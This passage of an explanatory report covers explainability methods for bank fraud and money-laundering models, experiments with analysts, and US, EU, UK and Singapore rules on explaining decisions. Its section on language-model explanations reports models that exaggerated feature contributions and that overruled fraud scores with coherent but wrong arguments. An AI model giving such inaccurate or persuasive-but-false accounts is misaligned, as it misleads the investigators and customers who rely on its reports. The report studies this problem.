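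Even a model's developers can misread the shares. Zhang and colleagues report that low activity pushed scores down, and conclude that an inactive account is a stronger sign of a money mule than a busy one. This conclusion appears to be backwards, because they define a negative share as lower risk.

*Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026) notes that overlapping features cause a further problem. If a model uses both the 30-day and 90-day totals of an account's payments, SHAP may divide the credit between them, and each may look unimportant. A feature's share of the credit can also change abruptly between similar customers. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) shows a model in which age has a positive share for one person and a negative share for another of almost the same age.

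### What would have changed the decision?

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have prevented the flag. The program looks for the imaginary case most similar to the real one that scores below the threshold:

minimise the distance between x and x′, subject to score(x′) < threshold

Here x is the real case and x′ the imaginary one. If the threshold in the example were 0.10, either an older account (0.03) or slower withdrawals (0.05) would have prevented the flag. So the flag depended on the combination, which the shares don't show.

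Counterfactuals can help someone whose application a bank has refused, because they can reveal a mistake in the bank's records. But many different changes would usually reverse the decision, and the applicant can't make some of them, such as having an older account. A launderer could also use a counterfactual to learn how to avoid the next flag.

A bank can use counterfactuals to test whether a model's stated reason is the real one. If a language model escalates an alert and cites a transfer abroad, the bank can change the destination and see whether the decision changes. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) proposes counterfactual checks for language models that sort laundering alerts.

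### Finding the payments behind a graph model's score

A graph neural network's score may depend on payments between other accounts, so a list of the flagged account's own features is not enough. GNNExplainer, a widely used program, looks for the part of the graph that mattered:

1. It collects all the payments close enough to influence the score.
2. It gives each payment a weight between 0 and 1, which controls how much of its information gets through.
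3. It adjusts the weights so that the network's prediction stays the same while as little information as possible gets through.
4. It presents the payments with the highest weights as the explanation.

For a scatter-gather scheme, the ideal result would be the payments into and out of the intermediaries, without their groceries and rent.

Developers sometimes present a network's attention weights as an explanation, since the network has already calculated them. But a neighbour with a high attention weight may have little effect on the score, because the effect also depends on what its message contains.

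### Is the explanation faithful?

An explanation is faithful if it names what the model actually used. Researchers commonly test this in two ways, which *BAGEL* (2022) applies to graphs:

comprehensiveness = full score − score without the named features

sufficiency gap = full score − score with only the named features

If an explanation of the example names only the new account, its comprehensiveness is 0.20 − 0.03 = 0.17, which is high, so the model's score depended on that feature. The sufficiency gap is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15, which is also high, so the explanation leaves out something important.

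*GInX-Eval* (2023) sets out a common objection to these tests. Deleting part of a graph can produce a graph unlike any in the training data, such as one where an account sends money it never received. The score may then change because the input is strange, not because the deleted part was important.

In *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, Uddin and Aziz (2026) tested SHAP on 590,540 online card payments. They measured how consistently it ranked the features across 30 random samples, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). Explanations for XGBoost scored 0.99. Those for an LSTM, a neural network that processes payments in sequence, scored 0.50, and their faithfulness was close to random when they named five features.

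Uddin and Aziz's explanations of a graph network scored a perfect 1.00 for consistency, but they covered only the network's final layers. Those layers receive a single summary that already combines each payment with its neighbours, so the explanations don't show which neighbours mattered. Consistency also proves little by itself, since a program that always named the same feature would be perfectly consistent.

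### A graph framework tested on planted laundering

In *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026), Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues tested explanations of a graph model directly on laundering patterns. Their framework combines a graph network that uses attention, GNNExplainer, and a method for estimating how certain each prediction is. It explains one flagged payment at a time by listing related payments. The lists are meant for investigators, who might use them in suspicious activity reports, but no investigators took part in the tests.

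The researchers took 35 laundering payments from a small AMLworld dataset and compared each explanation with the rest of the planted scheme:

overlap = payments in both ÷ payments in either

The average overlap was 21.4% for GNNExplainer, 10.5% for attention weights and 1.0% for payments chosen at random. If the explanation and the scheme each contain ten payments, an overlap of 21.4% means they share three or four.

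The results varied greatly by pattern, though only five payments were tested for each. GNNExplainer's overlap was 35% for fan-ins but 8% for gather-scatters, where attention weights reached 13%. GNNExplainer's overlap for stacks was 4%, mainly because three-quarters of the scheme was too far away for the network to use.

This is useful evidence that the lists would point investigators towards related laundering payments. The test doesn't measure whether the model used those payments, though Shahbazi and colleagues call it a test of faithfulness. If the network had flagged a payment because of its currency, a faithful explanation would have little overlap with the scheme. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) says more generally that a person's idea of the right explanation may not match how a model reaches its output. To test faithfulness, the researchers could have removed the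 listed payments and measured how much the score fell.

The framework's certainty estimates, which are meant to separate clear cases from ambiguous ones that need human review, are also less helpful than they sound. At the main setting, the framework marked no payments as ambiguous and 14.6%, or about 180,000, as clearly illicit. The test set contained only 2,094 laundering payments, so about 99% of the "clearly illicit" labels were wrong.

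### Experiments with professional fraud analysts

A faithful explanation may still be useless to the person reading it. Two experiments at the fraud-detection company Feedzai tested this with the same three professional analysts. The analysts reviewed real payments to an online retailer that were hard for the retailer's random forest model to classify.

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave the analysts 1,300 payments, half of them fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the payment details, then the details and the model's score, and finally an explanation as well. Each explanation listed six features and came from one of three programs:

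- SHAP, in its TreeSHAP version.
- LIME, which makes slightly altered copies of the payment and fits a simple model to their scores.
- TreeInterpreter, which follows the payment through each tree and records how the score changes at each question.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions. They kept the actual fraud rate of 15%, used 500 payments for each condition, and let analysts pass doubtful payments to a senior colleague. They also added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

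The main measure was the share of possible revenue that the analysts' decisions lost. A missed fraud counted as a loss of three times its value, and a wrongly declined payment as 0.8 times its value.

| What the analysts saw | 2021 accuracy | 2021 seconds per payment | 2022 accuracy | 2022 seconds per payment | 2022 revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
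| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

In the first experiment, showing the score reduced accuracy to about chance level. Adding explanations seemed to recover most of the loss, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant.

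In the second experiment, the score made analysts faster and more accurate. Adding a genuine explanation slowed them down without significantly changing accuracy or lost revenue, and showing random features instead did about as well. The times include ten minutes for each payment that analysts passed to a senior colleague, and the score seems to have saved time mostly by reducing these referrals.

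The second experiment is better evidence because its conditions were closer to the analysts' normal work. Approving every payment would have been 85% accurate, which is more accurate than the analysts were. But if fraudulent and honest payments had the same average value, approving them all would have lost about 13% of possible revenue, more than the analysts lost in any condition.

Explanations did make the analysts more confident. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP and 36% with LIME. A bank that only asked its analysts whether they liked the explanations could easily conclude that the explanations worked.

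Both experiments have important limits. They used only three analysts, who all saw the conditions in the same order, so practice may have affected the results. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts gradually learned to ignore the explanations. This would have favoured the random features, which were shown near the end. The researchers did not test counterfactuals or readable models. The SHAP and TreeInterpreter explanations for a payment had only about half of their listed features in common.

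*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019), a larger but less realistic study, also found no benefit from SHAP. Its 159 participants did simplified tasks. In the first experiment, 102 students judged whether a model had correctly predicted that someone earned more than $50,000. They were right 61% of the time with SHAP and 59% without it, and found the tasks equally demanding with and without it.

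In interviews, the Feedzai analysts said they wanted explanations they could easily check against the payment data. One stopped using explanations that made no sense, while another double-checked every one. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) found similar behaviour among analysts who look for crimes by the same offender, with analysts often checking the software's suggestions using their traditional methods.

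### Explanations written by language models

OCBC's analysts found charts of SHAP shares slow to interpret, so the bank now has a language model turn the ten largest shares into a short text. An analyst might read that money coming in has risen suddenly compared with the account's usual level, instead of seeing a feature name and a number. Three analysts used the system for a month and said the texts made alerts easier to judge. The trial had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether their decisions improved.

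Zhang and colleagues also had evaluators score the texts that three language models wrote for 20 alerts. The model that OCBC chose, GPT-OSS-120B, averaged 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy but 2.9 for completeness. Common errors across the three models included exaggerating a feature's share, occasionally by a factor of ten, and misreading the ratio of money in to money out. All 20 alerts concerned confirmed mules, so the test could not show whether a fluent text makes a false alert more convincing.

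Sharma's experiment gives some reason to worry about this. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, investigated 60 simulated payments that a fraud model had found difficult, half of them fraudulent. The language model could look up the fraud model's score, the SHAP shares, the accounts' connections and similar past cases. It was right 65.0% of the time, while flagging every payment with a score of at least 0.5 was right 71.7% of the time. The difference is only four cases and could be due to chance.

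The language model overruled the score in eight cases and was wrong in six, often with a coherent argument. In one case, its explanation described a score of 0.677 as "the strongest piece of evidence" for fraud, but the model cleared the fraudulent payment because it closely resembled an honest one. No analysts took part, so the experiment does not show whether such arguments would have misled a person.

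Studies outside finance have had better results. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered questions about whom to trust, and explanations from a language model raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. In *ContextBuddy* (2025), people reviewing computer security alerts were right 86.5% of the time when software guided them to relevant information and 65.4% of the time without help. A second version of the guidance brought no improvement. *From Text to Trust* (2025) found that people made better decisions when an algorithm chose which parts of a language model's analysis to show them.

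These results suggest that choosing the right information for a task may help more than listing a model's most influential features. But some of the improvement may come from seeing the software's answer rather than from the explanation. The second Feedzai experiment separated these two effects.

### Should banks use only readable models?

A bank could avoid most of these problems by using a model that people can read, such as a short list of rules, a small decision tree or a weighted sum. The explanation is then the calculation itself, so it is always faithful. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues against relying on explanations of opaque models for high-stakes decisions. One of her reasons, according to *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring*, is that such explanations leave out information that a decision-maker would normally consider.

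The main objection to readable models is that they miss more crime and flag more innocent people. Uddin and Aziz's results support this. Among 118,108 test payments, 4,133 of them fraudulent, logistic regression, a readable model, caught about 1,470 frauds and wrongly flagged about 3,900 honest payments. XGBoost caught about 1,630 and wrongly flagged about 1,050. Logistic regression also did much worse than a random forest on the Elliptic Bitcoin data.

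OCBC's experience suggests the same. Each month, investigators confirmed about 129 mules from the 211 alerts raised by the bank's old rules (61%) and about 269 from the 302 raised by its new model (89%). The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the new alerts came with explanations that may have influenced the investigators, and hand-written rules are not the best readable alternative to the model.

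Logistic regression may not be the best readable model. It cannot learn combinations of features unless somebody adds them, and Uddin and Aziz tested no other readable model. Shahbazi and colleagues describe GARG-AML, a readable score that uses the graph to flag accounts for smurfing, the practice of splitting money into small transfers through many accounts. It needs no labels, and at low thresholds it matched or beat tree models and graph networks on AMLworld.

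The evidence therefore doesn't justify using only readable models, but a bank should test a good readable model on its own data before it accepts an opaque one. If the readable model catches nearly as much crime with no more wrongful flags, the bank has little reason to choose a model that is harder to check.

The choice between an opaque model and a readable one also depends on what happens after a flag. If an opaque model only ranks laundering alerts, an investigator still has to find reasons for suspicion in the payments themselves, and can dismiss the alert if there are none. When software refuses an application automatically, nobody looks for independent reasons, and the model's calculation is the only explanation the bank can give. The case for a readable model is much stronger for these automatic refusals, even if the model catches somewhat less fraud.

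## What do regulators expect banks to explain?

Regulators in the United States and the European Union expect a bank to understand its models well enough to defend them to a supervisor. Customers have narrower rights. In both places, they can usually demand reasons when fraud software rejects their loan application, but generally not when their payments set off a laundering alert.

### The US guidance on models

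From 2011, US supervisors relied on guidance known as SR 11-7, which called for banks to review every model at least once a year. On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced it with a shorter text, which the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) summarises. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. It excludes fixed rules that are not based on such theories. A rule that raises an alert when a café's cash deposits over a fortnight exceed a limit is therefore not a model, though it could count as one if the bank used statistical analysis to set the limit. Boosted trees that rank the resulting alerts are a model.

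How closely a bank should check a model depends partly on its purpose and on how much business relies on it. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's comparison of the old and new guidance, *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies generally consider models that help a bank meet legal requirements riskier than others. Models that detect money laundering are in that group.

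The agencies still recommend three kinds of check, known together as validation and monitoring. For a laundering model, they might work like this:

1. **Conceptual soundness.** Before the bank uses the model, a validator asks whether its design and data make sense. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* lists measures of interpretability among the things to consider, so a validator might use SHAP to look for features that shouldn't matter.
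2. **Outcomes analysis.** The validator compares the model's scores with what investigators later found. Selective labels limit this check.
3. **Monitoring.** The bank keeps measuring the model's performance, since customers and criminals change their habits.

The new text sets no timetable for repeating these checks and puts less weight on who does them. The quality of a validation now depends on its rigour "rather than on organizational structure" (quoted in Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026). If a bank buys a model whose vendor keeps parts of it secret, the agencies suggest that the bank develop an understanding of the model and monitor its results.

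The guidance is not compulsory, and the OCC states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, however, the agencies keep their power to act when poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. A month after the new guidance, the OCC issued an order against Community Federal Savings Bank, whose software closed most of its alerts.

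The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering without replacing it. This removed some burden on banks, but also the assurance that a simple tool flagging payments on a single factor did not count as a model and that banks need not duplicate independent tests. Banks now have to work out such points from the general guidance.

### What applies to AI agents

The April guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, meaning systems that write text or carry out tasks, on the grounds that they are "novel and rapidly evolving". If an American bank copied OCBC's system for finding money mules, the guidance would cover the boosted trees that score each customer but not the language model that turns the scores into text. The bank would rely on its ordinary risk management for the language model.

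The agencies promised to ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, but they do not appear to have published that request by early December 2026.

The OCC has given its examiners a framework, which it announced on 4 November in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The administration now uses "super intelligence" as its term for artificial intelligence. The framework mainly concerns generative and agentic systems, and its examples include fraud detection and credit decisions.

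OCC (2026) suggests judging a system by the harm it could do, not by how sophisticated it is. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By that reasoning, an agent that closes money-laundering alerts needs tighter controls than one that prepares cases for an investigator.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability among the factors a bank may consider when it classifies a system. The law firm's summary also distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each output before the bank acts on it, from a human "on the loop", who watches the system and can step in. An investigator who signs off on every closed alert is in the loop, but a manager who reviews weekly samples may not even be on the loop, because that role requires a practical ability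 to intervene.

The framework creates no new duties for banks, but it indicates what examiners may ask. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that questions about AI had already become part of routine examinations. In September, the umbrella group for state supervisors, whose members oversee about 79% of US banks, published its own questions and risk tiers, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

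### FinCEN's offer to banks that use AI

FinCEN's proposed rule of April 2026 would limit penalties mostly to significant or systemic failures. Effective use of AI would also count in a bank's favour. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists it among the factors that its director would consider before deciding whether to take action against a bank.

The law firm Paul Weiss quotes the proposal as requiring "demonstrable outputs" that show the bank's programme works, so buying the software would not be enough. The proposal gives machine learning, generative AI and federated learning as examples of suitable tools. FinCEN also promises that responsible experiments will not by themselves expose a bank to more enforcement.

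A bank might struggle to produce that evidence, since it cannot measure how much laundering its model misses. Below-the-line tests would probably be the most convincing evidence.

FinCEN adds that it shares the industry's concerns about applying the principles of model risk management to anti-money-laundering programmes. It also does not want examiners and auditors to replace a bank's reasonable judgement with their own. Both points could make it easier for a bank to adopt a model that is hard to explain.

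But the proposal doesn't excuse a bank that ignores its own tests. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026) gives the example of a bank whose testing shows that a new type of customer is high-risk. If the bank keeps treating those customers as low-risk, its programme is not "reasonably designed", and the limits on enforcement do not protect it.

The rule does not appear to be final yet. Comments closed on 9 June, and the Federal Reserve issued a matching proposal in July. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described both as proposals on 26 October. FinCEN plans for the rule to take effect 12 months after it issues the final version, so banks are unlikely to have to follow it before December 2027.

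### Reasons for refusing credit

The strongest American right to an explanation comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B. A lender generally must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses credit, it must give its reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them.

The reasons a lender gives applicants must be specific and include the principal ones. They must also "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", a requirement that the CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) quotes. Telling applicants that they failed the lender's internal standards or scored too low is not enough. However, the lender need not explain why a factor counted against them. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

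The commentary also describes how to pick the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. One accepted method compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants. In this invented example, the applicant scored too low for a loan:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average points | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent applications for credit | 2 | 25 | 23 |
| Time at current address | 5 | 20 | 15 |
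| Income | 30 | 35 | 5 |

The lender would name the number of recent applications first and the time at the current address second.

This works well for a weighted sum, in which every factor has its own points. Boosted trees don't assign points to factors, so a lender has to estimate each factor's contribution. SHAP is a natural choice because its shares also measure differences from an average score. But different programs can pick out different features, as SHAP and TreeInterpreter did at Feedzai. Two lenders with identical models could therefore send the same applicant different reasons, even if both used reasonable methods.

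In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that it cannot give specific and accurate reasons, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reports. In 2023 the bureau added that lenders cannot just tick the nearest reason on its sample form if that reason does not reflect what the model used.

The CFPB withdrew its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) in May 2025. It has marked its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) as archived, which does not establish that the circular was withdrawn. The duty comes from the Act and the regulation, so withdrawing the 2022 circular removed only the bureau's interpretation. The 2026 changes to Regulation B concerned discrimination and left the duty in place.

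### When the reason is suspected fraud

A bank's duty to give reasons appears to apply when it refuses a loan because of a fraud model. Regulation B defines the refusals it covers and lists several exceptions, but suspected fraud is not one of those exceptions. Whether software or a person made the decision also makes no difference.

The exceptions exclude much of what fraud models do. A lender generally doesn't have to give reasons when it declines a credit card payment at a till. The duty also doesn't apply when a bank refuses someone an ordinary current account, because that isn't a refusal of credit. But if the bank relied on a report from a company such as ChexSystems, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the company and tell the customer how to dispute the report.

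A bank may worry that precise reasons will teach fraudsters what to change. "We could not verify your identity" helps them less than a list of the signals the model flagged. But the vaguer reason is lawful only if it accurately describes the factors the model used. If the model flagged the applicant's device, and nobody tried to verify her identity, that reason would be hard to defend.

Banks can give customers reasons for their decisions even though suspicious activity reports are secret. On 2 September 2026, FinCEN and the federal banking regulators issued a joint statement confirming that banks may discuss the facts behind a report as long as they do not reveal whether one exists. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may tell a customer that an account restriction or closure relates to suspected fraud. The statement changed no rules, but it makes it harder for banks to justify giving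 no explanation.

### How the EU's AI Act treats fraud and laundering models

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on uses it lists as high-risk. The list includes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, but makes an exception for those "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". A bank can therefore use one model to predict repayment and another to detect fraud on the same loan application, and only the repayment model is classed as high-risk.

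The difference matters to customers because Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that rely on most of the listed high-risk systems. They can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right would cover a customer refused for a low credit score but not one refused as a suspected fraudster, although an accusation of fraud is more serious.

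A bank probably can't avoid the duties by calling a credit model a fraud model. If one score both detects false identities and predicts who will fail to repay, the bank is using it to judge creditworthiness.

The list does not mention banks' models for detecting money laundering. It covers some systems used by the police or on their behalf, but a bank that monitors payments to meet its own legal duties is not ordinarily acting for the police. The Act's preamble also states that the agencies receiving banks' reports do not fall into the police category when they carry out administrative analysis.

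Banks could still fall under the Act's ban, in force since February 2025, on systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from a profile of that person or their character traits. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the ban can extend to a bank screening its customers for money laundering. A model that flagged customers only for their age and nationality would probably breach it. Flagging customers for activity in their accounts should be allowed, because the ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on facts linked to a crime.

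For credit scoring, the high-risk duties include managing risks, checking training data, keeping records and arranging human oversight. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, Article 86 has little practical effect on credit decisions because it depends on the same high-risk classification.

### The SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings

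For now, European customers rely mainly on data-protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When a bank relies on the contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

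Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have made that right more useful.

The first concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA would describe its method only in outline, and argued that the lender had made the decision. Applicants in this position could not get a full explanation from either company, because the lender did not know how the score worked and the credit bureau was not responsible for the refusal. In December 2023 the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

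The second began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to learn, in plain terms, which of her personal data had been used and how. A complicated formula would not be enough. An acceptable explanation could describe how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

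Dun & Bradstreet objected that this would expose trade secrets. The court ruled that a company must show the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

Neither ruling concerned fraud, but their reasoning probably also applies to a fraud score bought from another company. A bank has a better argument for withholding details in fraud cases, because EU countries can restrict these rights by law to help prevent crime. How much it can withhold therefore depends on where the customer lives.

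Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. If an employee genuinely reviews a refusal, the customer may lose the right to learn about the logic behind it, even if the employee agrees with the model. The customer can still ask for a copy of their personal data.

### The human-review clause for laundering checks

The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Regulation applies from 10 July 2027. Article 76 lets banks make decisions with automated systems, including AI, on three conditions:

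- The system may use only data that the bank collected through its customer checks, which include the monitoring of payments.
- A person must meaningfully review certain decisions.
- The customer can obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except where it concerns a report to the authorities.

The second condition covers decisions to accept, refuse or drop a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, and to make checks on a customer stricter or looser. It does not cover closing an alert, so the clause protects customers from automatic exclusion but does little to stop software from dismissing alerts about a launderer before anyone reads them.

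It also leaves open what counts as meaningful. An employee who approves 300 account closures a day is probably not checking them. The Feedzai experiments suggest that adding an explanation to the screen would not necessarily help.

The exception in the third condition may cover many account closures. A bank that drops a customer over suspected laundering will often have filed a report, and a full explanation of the closure could reveal that report. The bank could still explain closing an account because of missing documents or an unanswered question.

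### Britain and Singapore

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally permits software alone to make significant decisions, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as a person's health or religion. The bank must tell the customer about the decision and let them respond, ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. It can withhold information if disclosing it would make crime harder to prevent or detect.

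The Financial Conduct Authority has said it does not plan special rules for AI and will rely on existing ones, such as the duty to seek good outcomes for retail customers. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, has had principles on model risk since 2024. In them, it asks larger banks to consider how hard a model is to interpret when deciding how closely to oversee it.

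Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, published voluntary principles in 2018 under which customers can ask what data a system used about them and how that data affected the decision. In the same document, the authority warned that too much openness could help people manipulate a model. In November 2025 it proposed broader guidelines on AI risk that cover generative AI and agents, which the American guidance leaves out.

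### What the bunq case decided

In October 2022, the Dutch online bank bunq won a case that people often cite as permission to use AI against money laundering. De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch supervisor, had ordered bunq to change how it checked customers. Banks usually ask new customers what they want an account for and how much they earn, but bunq preferred to infer much of this from data, including how customers used their accounts.

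The Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for such disputes, ruled largely in bunq's favour on this point. The law required banks to achieve a result but left them to choose the method. If the supervisor thought bunq's method inadequate, it had to show why, and it had not done so. The supervisor won on other points, including bunq's checks on the source of some politically exposed persons' money.

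The ruling mostly concerned what a bank must know about its customers. It did not decide whether a bank may use a model it cannot explain, or what a flagged customer is entitled to be told. It suggests that a Dutch supervisor cannot reject a model merely for being unconventional. A bank would still need evidence that its model works, because otherwise the supervisor could easily show that the model doesn't.

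Although bunq won in court, the supervisor announced a €2.6 million fine against it in 2025 for not properly investigating signs of possible laundering in 2021 and 2022. The court had accepted bunq's way of gathering information, but the bank still had to act on what it found.

### One refused loan under both systems

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan of 10,000 dollars or euros from a computer at her local library. Three fraudsters have used the same computer, and her phone number is only two days old. Her income and credit history are fine, but the bank's boosted-tree model gives her a fraud score above the threshold, and the bank's software automatically rejects her application within seconds.

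In the United States, the applicant can demand the principal reasons for the bank's decision. An accurate answer might be that the bank had linked her device to other applications and that her phone number was new. The bank does not have to reveal the threshold or how much each fact counted. If it also used a credit bureau's report, it must name the bureau. If it files a suspicious activity report, it cannot tell her, but it must still give her the reasons for its decision.

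**In the EU**, she has no right to an explanation under the AI Act, because the model detects fraud. Under the GDPR, she can ask the bank to have a person reconsider the decision and to explain how the software used her data. A good explanation would be that the application would have passed from a device with no link to fraud. The bank may first ask her to prove her identity, since it should not give personal data to a possible impostor. Proving her identity may also be the quickest way to clear her of suspicion.

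A new EU directive on consumer credit, due to apply from 20 November 2026, strengthens the right to a human explanation when software assesses whether a borrower can repay. It is unclear whether this would help her, because the bank never got as far as assessing whether she could repay.

| Who wants to know | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant, if software decided alone | Specific principal reasons | How the software used her data, and a human review, subject to national limits |
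| The applicant, if an employee also reviewed the case | The same reasons | A copy of her data, but perhaps not the model's logic |
| The bank's supervisor | Evidence that the bank manages the model's risks | The same, under general banking rules |

The American right, under Regulation B, is stronger in that it still applies in full when an employee takes part in the decision. The GDPR's is broader because it isn't limited to credit. If software alone refused a customer a current account, she could invoke the GDPR but not Regulation B.

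The explanation may not get her the loan under either system. In the United States, the bank need not reconsider after giving its reasons. In the EU, the reviewer may decide that three frauds from one computer are enough reason to refuse her.

### Do the rules ask too much or too little?

American banks have complained mostly about the effort involved. Orrick reports that examiners had applied the 2011 guidance more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. The lawyers Mogilnicki and Stein (2023) argued in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law* that the bureau's second circular on credit refusals contradicted the law and created uncertainty.

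The OCC and FinCEN now largely share the industry's view of the burden. But an American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, criticizes the agencies for leaving bankers to sort out many of the problems of AI agents themselves. A bank that wants an agent to close alerts might prefer a clear rule to having to guess what an examiner will accept.

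Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools for checking that AI systems operate safely. Those tools may not be enough if examiners cannot easily use them. In October 2026, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent limits on criticising banks, warning that the limits could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

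Consumer advocates want to keep existing duties. The National Consumer Law Center published a paper on the "continued vitality" of guidance that the CFPB withdrew. In Europe, consumer and digital-rights groups opposed the amendments that delayed parts of the AI Act. In Britain, the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded in January 2026 that the authorities' wait-and-see approach to AI risked serious harm to consumers, and asked the Financial Conduct Authority for practical guidance by the end of the year.

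In 2025, the European Banking Authority compared the AI Act's requirements for credit scoring with existing banking law and found no significant contradictions. Banks may still have to document the same model twice, once under each set of rules.

The complaints about burden are most convincing for small banks and simple models, where an annual review may cost more than the errors it prevents. They are less convincing as objections to testing, which exposed the problem at Merrill Lynch. A rule that dropped the fixed timetable but required every bank to test what its software dismisses would meet much of the industry's objection. Supervisors would also learn more from those tests than from a description of how the model calculates its scores.
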